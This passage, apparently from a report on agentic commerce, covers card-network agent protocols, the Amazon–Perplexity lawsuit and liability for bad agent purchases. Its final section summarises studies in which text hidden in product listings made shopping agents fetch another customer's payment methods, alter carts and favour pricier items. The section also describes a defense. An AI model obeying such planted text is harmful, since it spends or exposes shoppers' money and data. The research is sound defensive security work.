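The protocol builds on RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing parts of a web request. Browsers and bots normally name themselves in a line of text called the user-agent string, which anyone can fake. A signature is much harder to fake. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe the process from Cloudflare's side. Together with VentureBeat's account of registration, it goes like this:

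1. The agent's developer applies to Visa's Intelligent Commerce program. Visa vets the agent and gives it a signing key, and a directory that Visa hosts lists the matching public key.
2. The agent requests a product page from a shop. Its software signs the name of the site and the address of the page. It attaches the key's ID, a start and end time (an hour apart in Cloudflare's example), a random value for one-time use, and a tag that marks the visit as browsing or paying.
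3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, confirms that the request has a signature and looks up the key in the directory.
4. It checks the time and the tag, and rejects the request if it has recently seen the same random value. A thief who copied the request therefore can't reuse it.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and verifies the signature with the public key.
6. The agent can also pass on whether the shopper already has an account with the shop and, if the shop wants them, payment details.
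7. The shop decides what to do. It could, for instance, let registered agents browse but keep checkout for people.

The details are still easy to get wrong. Lohe and Allen's sample request uses a general tag for bots, so it would fail the tag check they describe a few lines later.

A valid signature shows that a registered agent sent the request, but not how much the user allowed the agent to spend. The tag is only the agent's own statement of whether it means to buy. The protocol therefore covers identity and leaves authority mostly to other systems.

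Visa's vetting might cover an agent's behavior, but a shop can't tell how much. A Visa executive told VentureBeat that approved agents meet the company's "standards for trust and reliability" but didn't give the criteria. Visa declined to disclose how many agents it had approved. VentureBeat raised the concern that the process could favor large technology companies over startups. The approval, like any certificate, can also go out of date when a developer changes the model.

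Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* addresses merchants "who want to securely recognize and transact with Visa-approved AI agents". Other shops can ignore it. But Lohe and Allen announced that Cloudflare would build a ready-made rule to let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defenses. If most shops switched on that rule and blocked all other bots, registration would become a practical requirement for agents.

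That works only against agents that a shop can detect, which leaves out those that fill in checkout pages as a person would.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard's scheme covers more of the payment itself. Fourez (2025) writes in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they may transact on its network. Each agent gets an identifier and pays with *agentic tokens*, which replace the card number and mark the transaction as an agent's.

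Suppose a registered agent buys a $60 kettle from a small shop. It signs its web requests in much the same way as under Visa's protocol, and the company that delivers the shop's web pages can check the signature. At checkout the agent enters a version of Mastercard's token that fits the ordinary card fields. The shop doesn't have to write new code.

A shop that integrates more closely with agents can also receive what Mastercard calls purchase intent data, which includes the cart, the spending limit and the period in which the permission is valid. This information about the agent's authority could help the shop in a dispute, but the shop selling the kettle can make the sale without it.

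In practice, the registration rule can bind only agents that identify themselves as agents when they pay, although Fourez's wording suggests that no agent may use a Mastercard without registering. If a shopper gives her ordinary card number to an unregistered agent and it types the number into a web page, the payment looks like a normal online order to the network.

The tokens still support the argument that proof of authority will become a condition of payment, because they let issuers recognize the charges for which they might require a mandate. Mastercard has also been working to bring issuers in. PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard Upgrades Agentic Commerce Platform Ahead of the Holidays* reported a plan to open Agent Pay to all US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, and Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* gave February 2026 as the date for enabling issuers across Latin America and the Caribbean.

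In September 2026 Mastercard added a virtual card that a person can hand to an agent. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the agent can then buy online without checking in before each purchase. The cardholder can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or insist on approving each order. Mastercard doesn't require any of these limits, although it has published one of the most detailed specifications for proving what an agent's limits are.

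### What the networks could compel

Card networks can impose technical changes on banks and payment companies. Marqeta runs card programs for other firms, and its *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026) lists dozens of network changes, most of them mandatory and due in October. One requires banks in several regions to support an indicator for Visa's Digital Commerce Authentication Program, which has its own standards for the data sent with a payment. Another adds codes that identify Mastercard's digital commerce programs. None of the changes Marqeta planned to build mentions AI agents.

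Visa can also enforce such rules. Visa (2026) warned US merchants that payments with substandard data would not qualify for the authentication program and might lead to "compliance enforcement". Visa could treat agents' payments the same way.

Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) describes it as clarifying how merchants and consumers intend to automate buying and selling using preset criteria. Separately, Visa tells European merchants they can adopt the Trusted Agent Protocol however suits their existing systems.

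Both networks are meanwhile trying to attract as many agents and shops as possible, which gives them a reason not to turn any away:

- Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect, which Visa (2026) announced in April, is a single connection for shops and agent developers that works with any card network and any commerce protocol.
- Mastercard's Agent Connect accepts payment credentials from any network, as The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Connect for agentic commerce* reports. Mastercard's own security is an addition for those who pay by Mastercard.
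- Visa's Agentic Ready program lets banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. Visa describes it as preparation, so many issuers are presumably still finding out whether their systems can handle such payments.
- Visa has announced a directory of verified agents and merchants, along with an "Agent Score". According to Digital Watch's *Visa expands AI and stablecoin tools for programmable commerce*, the score shows a shop whether its website is ready for agents. It does not rate the agents.

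If only one network refused agents without mandates, those agents would probably switch to the other's cards. A common standard would reduce that risk, since both networks could adopt it at once. Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide told Sataua that the networks are in a "land grab for infrastructure standards" and that the winner could keep the commerce for decades. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) likewise finds them competing to own the authorization rules for payments between businesses. Networks competing this way could offer easy terms now and still impose strict ones later.

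### The FIDO working groups

The FIDO Alliance is the most likely source of a common standard, and in April 2026 it assigned the work to two groups. A new Agentic Authentication group is working on how users can delegate tasks to agents without sharing their passwords. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The Payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

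The groups have made modest progress since then. In May the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* still described both as developing their specifications. Kaushik's commentary explains how AP2 and Verifiable Intent fit together but does not set a standard. Once a specification is finished, the two networks that chair the Payments group could write it into their rules, and almost every shop that takes cards would then have to follow it.

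### Amazon and the Comet browser

Amazon has tried to block Perplexity's AI agent through legal action. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to click. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon throughout.

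Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar California law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the core of the complaint was that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping and refused to stop when asked.

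The case has gone back and forth:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2026 | Federal district court in California | Barred Comet's assistant from Amazon while the case continued |
| March 2026 | Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals | Put that order on hold before it took effect |
| August 4, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Vacated the order and sent the case back |
| September 10, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's request to reconsider |

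The district court thought it decisive that Amazon hadn't authorized the access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that it made no difference whether customers had let the assistant into their own accounts. On that reasoning, a mandate would not have helped Perplexity, because a mandate proves the user's permission and the dispute was over Amazon's.

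The Ninth Circuit focused on the narrower question of who had accessed Amazon's site. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Since the user's browser contacted Amazon, the user had accessed the site and Perplexity probably had not. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make people criminals just for using an AI browser.

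MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the opinion's warning that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." The court was careful, however, not to give shopping agents a general license. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes another line from the opinion: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

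The legal outcome could differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop directly. Ropes & Gray therefore advises developers that their systems' architecture matters. Such a legal test has little to do with whether an agent is safe. An assistant with no spending limit that works through the user's browser might pass a test that a carefully limited agent running in a data center fails.

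A footnote in the opinion expressly preserves Amazon's private terms of service. Contract terms can be effective. In an earlier case about copying data from LinkedIn, hiQ won an important ruling under the same anti-hacking law, then lost on breach of contract and agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. But Amazon's terms bind its customers, and suing them for using a browser would be unattractive. Commenting beneath McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users legally and sees no easy answer.

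### What the refusals are about

Amazon presents the dispute partly as a safety issue. It called Comet "uniquely reckless" in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Perplexity, however, argued that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

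Both companies have obvious reasons to say these things, but Amazon's conduct suggests it was more concerned with control than with unlimited spending. Before Comet's release, it told Perplexity to stay out, and its complaint was about disclosure and permission, not how much the assistant could spend. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which works only within Amazon.

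A little arithmetic shows why a large marketplace might refuse even a perfectly bounded agent. Suppose it earns an $8 commission on a $100 order, plus $5 from advertising when a person browses the site. An agent that ignores ads brings in only the $8. If the marketplace turns the agent away, a share *s* of those shoppers will come back and buy in person. Refusing the agent pays when

*s* × $13 > $8,

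or when *s* is above about 62%. A marketplace that people visit every week might expect that many to return, but a small kettle shop couldn't. A mandate changes nothing here because neither side of the inequality depends on the agent's authority.

If agents' mistakes cost the marketplace an average of $1 per order, agent orders are worth only $7, and refusing them is more profitable when *s* exceeds 54%. A mandate that prevented the mistakes would move the threshold back to 62%. Safety and advertising can therefore both contribute to a refusal, but advertising matters far more in this example. Without the $5 from advertising, 88% of the shoppers would need to return for refusal to be worthwhile, even with the mistakes.

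eBay's rules are more explicit than a general ban on bots. Its user agreement of February 2026 prohibits "buy-for-me agents" and any automated process that tries to place orders without human review, except with eBay's permission. Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other businesses, took a similar line in 2025. It added a notice to its stores' robots.txt files, which list a site's rules for bots, forbidding agents to complete a payment without a final review step. A robots.txt file can't block anything, so the notice works only on developers who choose to respect it.

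A final review by a person addresses the risk that an agent overspends, but it would also keep customers looking at the seller's pages, so we can't infer the motive from the rule alone. Shopify's later support for Google's UCP is more informative. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* lists Shopify as a backer, along with Walmart, Target, Etsy and Wayfair. UCP can carry mandates for purchases made while the user is absent, so Shopify seems willing to deal with agents that use a channel it has agreed to.

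Mastercard's sales pitch for Agent Connect also shows what shops worry about. It lists questions a seller of fitness equipment might have, such as which platforms and agents can access its products and how to keep control over its brand and customer relationships. Visa likewise promises that its protocol will preserve a shop's view of the customer behind the agent. Neither company leads with the risk of an agent overspending.

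In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products within a ChatGPT conversation. By March 2026 it had scaled the feature back after merchants complained that too few visits led to sales, according to Mastercard. Their complaint was not about agents having too much authority. OpenAI's new Wallet does let customers set limits, but these are meant to protect the customer.

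### Europe and China

The clearest mandatory requirement for evidence of authority is in European law. It requires strong customer authentication, which US networks leave optional, for electronic payments whether or not an agent is involved, with certain exemptions. A shopping agent therefore needs its user's authenticated approval before the bank will pay. In Visa's European program, issuers meet the requirement with Payment Passkeys, which let a cardholder approve a payment by fingerprint or face instead of a password.

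China's largest technology companies need such evidence less because they own most of the parties to the sale. Alibaba is connecting its AI assistant, Qwen, to the marketplace Taobao, the travel service Fliggy and the payment service Alipay, all of which belong to Alibaba or its affiliates. Tencent is doing much the same within WeChat.

If a user asks Qwen to order dinner through Taobao and pay with Alipay, the assistant, marketplace and wallet can all check records within one corporate group, so they don't need a signed credential that outsiders could verify. The group can still limit the assistant's spending, perhaps more reliably than separate companies could, but the user has to trust it to enforce limits on an assistant that brings it business. Mastercard argues that such closed systems give cleaner early results but can't reach beyond the companies they include. Mastercard would gain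 from an open system, but an agent that only works within Alibaba's services indeed can't compare their prices with a rival's.

### How many people let an agent pay

These rules affect few purchases so far. Mastercard estimates that agents make about 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions by number and 0.2% by value, which would make the average agent purchase half the size of the average online purchase. The true shares may be even lower. Stripe's agent orders over Black Friday weekend in 2026 equaled 0.05% of everything it had processed over the same weekend a year earlier. The Mastercard and Stripe figures cover different markets and probably use different definitions of an agent purchase.

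Surveys suggest that most people don't want to give up the final decision on purchases. Mastercard cites an Accenture survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, in which 9% were open to an agent that buys on its own within limits they set. Sataua reports on a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers, commissioned by ACI Worldwide, in which 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions fixed in advance, while more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Many more were interested in price-drop alerts (35%) and comparisons between retailers (35%).

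Both questions already described an agent with limits, and more than nine in ten people still weren't persuaded, which suggests that they want more than a spending cap. In Mastercard's own research, consumers also want strong privacy and security, and the ability to override, cancel or reverse what an agent has done. A mandate can't recover the $190 that an agent spent on the wrong coat if the purchase was within its limit.

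Answers like these are a poor guide to what people will do once agents are familiar. Mastercard notes that typing a card number into a website also felt reckless at first. Mastercard, Accenture and ACI Worldwide all sell services to companies preparing for agentic commerce, so they benefit from the finding that trust is what's missing.

For now, many shopping agents leave the final decision to the user. Meta's agent, Muse, can search for products and work through a checkout, but it shows the user the purchase for approval before paying. That would satisfy eBay's requirement for human review, but not its separate requirement for permission. Shops lose little today by turning away agents that buy without the user's approval, since few customers would send one.

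## Who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly

Liability may be the best reason to expect mandates to spread, because whoever pays for an agent's bad purchases has an incentive to ask for proof that the agent is authorized before the next purchase.

Suppose an agent charges a shopper's card $900 for a laptop she doesn't want. The shop paid $810 for the laptop and has already shipped it. Who bears the loss depends on what went wrong:

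| What happened | What the shopper can claim | Who bears the loss on a US card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent used her card number | Fraud | The shop, or the issuer if the payment went through a card network's agent program |
| Her own agent exceeded its $500 limit | Fraud, or a complaint about the order | Unsettled |
| Her agent kept to a $1,000 limit but misread her request | A complaint about the goods | The shop, unless it shows that the order matched the listing and the mandate |
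| The shop's text deceived her agent | A complaint about the goods | The shop, if she can prove the deception |

The last column doesn't include the company that provides the agent. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) says card rules never make that company pay for a chargeback, even when its software made the mistake. Chargeflow sells dispute services to shops, so it has a reason to stress their exposure. But OpenAI's Wallet terms are consistent with this claim, since OpenAI won't decide or fund chargebacks unless the law requires it. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* says large merchants can shift some of this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones usually can't.

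### A thief's agent

US law protects a shopper well if a thief gives her card number to his own agent. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps her loss at $50 when the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, also limits her loss if she reports the theft promptly.

The shop normally bears the rest. It can shift fraud losses to the issuer by using 3-D Secure, a system in which the issuer's software examines up to 150 pieces of data about the buyer and her device. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that agents fail this check because they connect from data centers, don't type or scroll like people, and can't receive the text message the issuer sends when it suspects fraud.

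Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that when a registered agent pays with a network token, however, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk under the existing rules for authenticated tokens. The networks have not yet created a liability shift specifically for agents, Suresh adds.

This division of losses counts against the theory that liability will make mandates more common. The issuer bears fraud losses mainly when the agent has already registered and can easily supply more proof. The shop bears them when an unregistered agent types a card number into a web page, and the shop can't ask for a mandate from a buyer it thinks is human.

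In the European Union, the shopper's bank must promptly refund a payment she didn't authorize. She bears none of the loss if the bank failed to require strong customer authentication, unless she acted fraudulently. European banks therefore have more reason than American ones to insist on proof that she approved the payment.

### An agent that overspends

Suppose the shopper gave her own agent the card and told it to spend no more than $500. Under the general law of agency, *actual authority* covers what an agent reasonably believes its principal wants it to do, so the agent's actual authority ends at $500. *Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes the agent may act because of something the principal said or did. If a company introduces someone to suppliers as its buyer, it may have to honor his $900 order even if it privately told him to stop at $500.

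This law developed for human agents, and software is not a legal person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, partly addresses this by letting two programs form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The shopper therefore can't cancel the purchase just because software made it, but the act doesn't settle whether she is bound when her software acts against her instructions.

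Regulation E protects her less than its definition of an unauthorized transfer suggests. The definition, quoted in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, depends on whether the person who made the transfer had "actual authority". But it excludes transfers by anyone she gave access to her account. The regulation's official commentary makes her fully liable even if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

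It is also unclear whether a program counts as a "person". If courts treated the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant under a different law, they might find that the shopper made the transfer herself. Klungness and colleagues regard the whole question as unresolved.

Visa has moved faster than the courts. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 require a registered agent provider to get the cardholder's consent, set an expiry date for her instructions and buy only within the criteria she set. But rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. So the agent that overspent has broken Visa's rules, but the cardholder may still owe the $900. She would keep any rights she has under federal law, and Visa hasn't explained how issuers should apply the rule in a dispute.

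Demand for mandates could weaken if the cardholder is liable for everything a registered agent does, because the issuer and the shop would mainly need proof that the agent was registered. The cardholder would be the one who needs someone to enforce the $500 limit.

Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. TinyFish found no dispute code for agents in Mastercard's chargeback guide of May 2026.

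In Europe, the $900 purchase should usually fail before there is anything to dispute, because the shopper never approved that amount and payee through strong customer authentication. Suresh warns that this requirement can also block legitimate agent purchases.

Card rules let a merchant charge a customer later under an earlier approval, as with a subscription. FBT Gibbons points out that this doesn't work when the agent chooses a shop the customer has never dealt with. European lawmakers agreed on replacement payment rules in November 2025, but these don't apply yet. The new rules focus on bank-transfer scams and outsourcing, so Chargeflow doubts that they will settle disputes over agents.

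### When seeing a limit hurts the seller

A shop can argue apparent authority only if it reasonably believed that the agent was authorized to make the purchase. Suppose the mandate permits one specific 13-inch laptop and the shop ships a 16-inch one. The shop can't argue that the agent seemed to have permission, because the limit is in the shop's own records. A shop that overlooked the limit has an even weaker case under AP2, which requires it to check the order against every limit it receives.

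A shop might therefore prefer not to see any limits, but the arithmetic mostly favors looking. Suppose 1% of agent orders exceed a limit that the shop could check. If the shop sees no mandates and its plea succeeds half the time, it earns $90 on half of those orders and loses $810 on the other half. The averages over all agent orders are:

| What the shop does | Average result per agent order from those that exceed a limit |
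|---|---|
| Sees no mandate and pleads apparent authority | −$3.60 |
| Receives mandates and refuses orders outside them | $0 |
| Receives mandates but doesn't check them | −$8.10 |

A shop would gain from not checking an agent's mandate only if its plea of ignorance succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even then, the advantage might not last. If most shops began asking for mandates, a court could find it unreasonable for a shop to accept a $900 order from an agent without one.

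However, a shop might honestly not know about the shopper's $500 cap. AP2 normally puts the price cap in the payment mandate, which the wallet provider checks and the shop may never read. The wallet provider would then find it much harder than the shop to claim that a $900 payment looked authorized.

### A purchase within the limit that nobody wanted

Suppose the shopper asks for a laptop that can edit video and costs less than $1,000. The agent misreads the request and buys a $900 model with a weak graphics chip. The agent had permission to spend the money, so the shopper has a complaint about the goods, not a fraud claim. Visa's closest dispute code is "Not as Described", but the laptop matches the shop's description.

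Suresh expects merchants to win many of these disputes, although each one costs money to fight. A mandate helps the merchant, because whoever judges the dispute has little evidence without one, and Suresh finds that issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

Federal law may not help the shopper either. In an example from FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. The shopper gave the agent access, so the payment may count as authorized under Regulation E. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person undo certain mistakes she makes when dealing with someone else's software, but it has no similar rule for mistakes her own software makes.

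In the EU, she could return the laptop, since consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. That right wouldn't help with travel. TinyFish repeats a law firm's example of an agent that books a flight on the right route and under budget, but leaves the traveler one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck her bags.

American Express has promised that in the future it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, but only if the agent is registered and sends American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. These terms are the clearest evidence that whoever pays for an agent's mistakes will ask for proof of what the customer meant to buy. American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa because it issues cards, runs the network and deals with merchants itself. It has not announced how much of the cost, if any, merchants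 will bear.

Liability can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's Wallet asks the user to approve each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, and asks again if a key detail changes, even though OpenAI doesn't fund the chargebacks. OpenAI may want users to trust the product, or its card-network partners may have wanted the check.

The law could also create demand for mandates without changing who pays for a wrong purchase. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, would have consumers choose whether an agent must confirm every contract, only those that meet set limits, or none. An agent provider that earns money from proposing a deal would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. The proposal doesn't allocate chargeback losses, and the European Parliament and Council could still change it.

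The UK is at an earlier stage. Chargeflow reports that the Treasury closed a consultation on agentic payments on October 6 and had published no response by mid-November. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) records the view that nobody can meaningfully assign responsibility until it is clear which service and which company the law regulates.

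### A shop that deceives the agent

If the shop advertises a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and ships one with 16, the shopper has an ordinary complaint and the shop should lose, whether it misled an agent or a person.

The case is harder when a shop misleads the agent with hidden text. Suppose the visible listing is accurate, but text that only software reads falsely states that this is the only laptop compatible with the shopper's camera. The laptop matches the listing, the price is within her limit, and her mandate is valid. AP2's signed records show what the agent bought and on what terms, but they need not include the hidden text that led to the purchase, so they could help the dishonest shop in a dispute.

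The shopper would need a log of what her agent read, which the agent's provider may hold. If the shop disappears before refunding her, the shop's bank can bear the loss. That bank would want to know more about the shops it serves, but a mandate contains no information about whether a shop is honest.

The shop might also be innocent, if a stranger planted the text in a product review. In that case the shop sold an accurately described laptop to an authorized agent, and the dispute looks much like one over a misread request.

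### When nobody can reverse the payment

Stablecoin payments have no chargebacks, so the buyer normally bears the loss in all four cases unless the seller refunds her or she wins in court. Regulation E's protections don't currently cover these payments either, according to Klungness and colleagues.

The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze or reverse a transfer, but FBT Gibbons notes that this generally takes a court order or a request from the authorities. That is little help to a buyer whose agent ordered an unsuitable laptop.

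*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes holding stablecoins in escrow and tying their release to delivery. It cites research that found attackers could get a seller to deliver without payment, or a buyer to pay without delivery, under x402's fixed-price scheme. Sellers can therefore lose money even when payments are final, and proof of the buyer's authority wouldn't prevent that.

### Authorization without accountability

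Current protocols record who authorized a payment much better than they determine who should pay when a payment goes wrong. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes Hu and Rong's six categories of trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A mandate offers proof and constraint, but compensating the shopper requires something closer to a stake, such as a bond.

AP2 doesn't supply that, as *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes. *RAILS* (2026) makes the related point that AP2 shows the agent had authority and x402 moves the money, but neither determines whether the agent did what it was supposed to do. Both papers propose systems to fill the gap, which is a reason to emphasize it.

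*SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, similarly concludes that existing designs offer partial guarantees at individual stages but don't reliably connect the user's intent, the payment and the service received.

Even the authorization can fail when several valid steps combine. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built mathematical models of x402, AP2, the Machine Payments Protocol, and OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol. For each model, they specified a property that should hold, such as that a shop delivers a service only after payment for that same service. They then used a program called Tamarin to try to prove the property or find a sequence of permitted steps that broke it.

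The researchers examined 86 cases. Of these, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 revealed undocumented inconsistencies. The researchers chose the cases, so these figures don't measure how often real payments fail. They supported ten representative findings with working attacks, checks of the software or executable traces.

Such flaws make it harder to decide who pays. If an agent used one $900 authorization twice, the shopper's bank would need the mandate's history to see that she had agreed to buy only one laptop.

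### Who has a financial reason to insist

Suppose 1% of agents' $900 purchases go bad, and requiring mandates would prevent half of those losses. Whoever bears them would save an average of $4.50 per purchase. But the requirement would also turn away some agents. If a company earns *m* on a purchase before such losses, the requirement pays as long as the share of purchases it loses is below

$4.50 / (*m* − $4.50).

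The result depends heavily on how much the company earns from each sale:

| Who bears the loss | Earnings on a $900 purchase | Share of purchases it can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| A shop with a 60% margin | $540 | 0.8% |
| The laptop shop | $90 | 5.3% |
| An issuer that earns a $15 fee | $15 | 43% |

The issuer has by far the strongest reason to insist on mandates, because it risks $900 to earn $15. A shop that demanded them today might lose most of its agent orders, since only 20% of the agent orders Forter counted went through a commerce protocol. If the laptop shop lost the other 80%, the requirement would pay off only if at least about 9% of agent purchases went bad, while 1.5% would be enough for the issuer.

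Nobody knows how close agents are to either figure. Chargeflow found no public data on how often agents' purchases are disputed. Issuers would also bear less of the loss than the table suggests if Visa's new rule lets them leave more of it with cardholders.

Another reason shops want to prevent disputes is that Visa monitors merchants whose fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of their online sales and number at least 1,500 a month. In one of Chargeflow's hypothetical examples, agents place 20% of a shop's orders, and 6% of those end in a dispute, compared with 0.6% of other orders. The shop's overall dispute rate is then 1.68%. Winning the disputes later wouldn't necessarily spare the shop from monitoring, so it would want a mandate that stops bad orders in advance.

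On small purchases, even a cheap mandate check can cost more than it saves. If requesting and checking a mandate cost five cents and prevented losses equal to 0.5% of the price, it would save money only on purchases above $10.

The case for mandates is therefore strongest for reversible payments of hundreds of dollars, especially for goods with thin margins or services that the seller can't resell after a cancellation. Issuers have the most reason to demand mandates when they carry the fraud risk, followed by sellers of things like electronics and travel. Suppliers that ship to businesses before payment have a similar reason, since a customer could deny its agent's authority and leave the invoice unpaid.

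## Whether a mandate still protects anyone when the agent is deceived

AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it relies on the limits in a mandate to cap the damage a deceived agent can do. This works only if the mandate contains limits that match what the user wanted. Security researchers who tested AP2 in 2026 found several ways this protection can fail.

In the first study, *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs, although only six of those rankings clearly contradicted the request. In ten other runs, a malicious user tried to obtain another customer's data and succeeded twice. The mandates stayed valid throughout. With so few runs, the true success rate of the data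 theft could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%, so the study shows that these attacks can work but not how often.

### Three things a shop's text can corrupt

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on one of AP2's own sample agents. The user, the agent and the wallet provider were all honest, but a malicious shop controlled the text of its listings. The researchers tried three kinds of attack:

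| What the text corrupts | What the deceived agent does | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credential lookup | Asks the wallet for another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| The signed cart | Adds an item, changes a price or gets the total wrong | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| The choice of product | Recommends a more expensive product because of a false claim about stock or product history | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

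The sample agents use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. The false claim deceived the older model only 23.3% of the time, so the three headline rates don't all describe the same agent.

The researchers also reworded the first two attacks until they worked better against an agent with no added defenses. The success rate rose from 32% to 90% for the credential lookup and from 14% to 56% for the cart. This seems a fair test, since a dishonest shop can experiment too.

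The false claim is the hardest of these attacks to filter out because it contains no instruction. If it were true, it would be a good reason to buy the more expensive product. The researchers counted recommendations here, not completed purchases, so a shopper who reviewed the cart could still reject the purchase, though she might well believe the same claim.

### What limits stop once someone fills them in

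AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents. Louck and colleagues attacked the one for purchases that the user confirms. This sample creates mandates with no constraints, and AP2's software finds no violation when the list of constraints is empty. If a developer built on the sample without adding limits, the agent's mandates would not restrict its purchases.

The other sample agent, for purchases made while the user is absent, fills in a list of allowed payees and a price range. Louck and colleagues didn't attack this agent directly. Instead, they applied its two kinds of limit to corrupted purchases that they had collected from 27 models:

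| What the deceived agent did | Cases | What the limits did |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to a different payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Accepted a price of $401.35 for a $349 product | 534 | A cap of $349 rejected all of them |
| Added an unrequested item without changing the total | 597 | The cap accepted all of them |
| Chose a more expensive product | 567 | A tight cap rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

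The two limits would stop about 74% of these purchases with a tight cap, but only 27% with a cap high enough to allow both the inflated price and the more expensive product. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so neither figure predicts what would happen in a real market.

A payee list and a tight cap in the mandate would have blocked most of the purchases that agents made without their users' approval. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes AP2 as no help in such cases, but that is true only when the mandate has no limits.

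Language models are also surprisingly bad at simple comparisons like these. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested five agents on manipulated shopping pages. GPT-5.1 handled pop-ups and banners well but continued to checkout when the price had changed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a violation rate of 90% on changed prices and 27% on extra items in the cart. Conventional software given the correct price would catch every one of those changes.

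No mandate can prevent the credential lookup, however, because the agent requests payment methods from the wallet before there is a cart to approve. Google accepted this flaw as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it.

### A defense that ignores the shop's text

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks compare what the agent does with what the user authorized and what the shop displayed. They don't assess whether a listing is honest.

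A-VIP prevents the agent from naming a customer when it looks up a credential. The agent supplies only the current session's ID, and the wallet provider works out whose session it is, so the agent cannot request a stranger's card. The agent gets back a single-use token that works only for that session, cart and shop.

For the cart, A-VIP records every listing at the moment the agent sees it. It then accepts the signed cart only if:

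- each product and price matches a recorded listing
- the quantity is within the user's request
- the total equals the sum of the lines
- the payment goes to the shop that displayed the product.

These checks blocked both kinds of attack in the researchers' tests without rejecting any legitimate purchases. They need no language model, and the whole process takes about 20 milliseconds.

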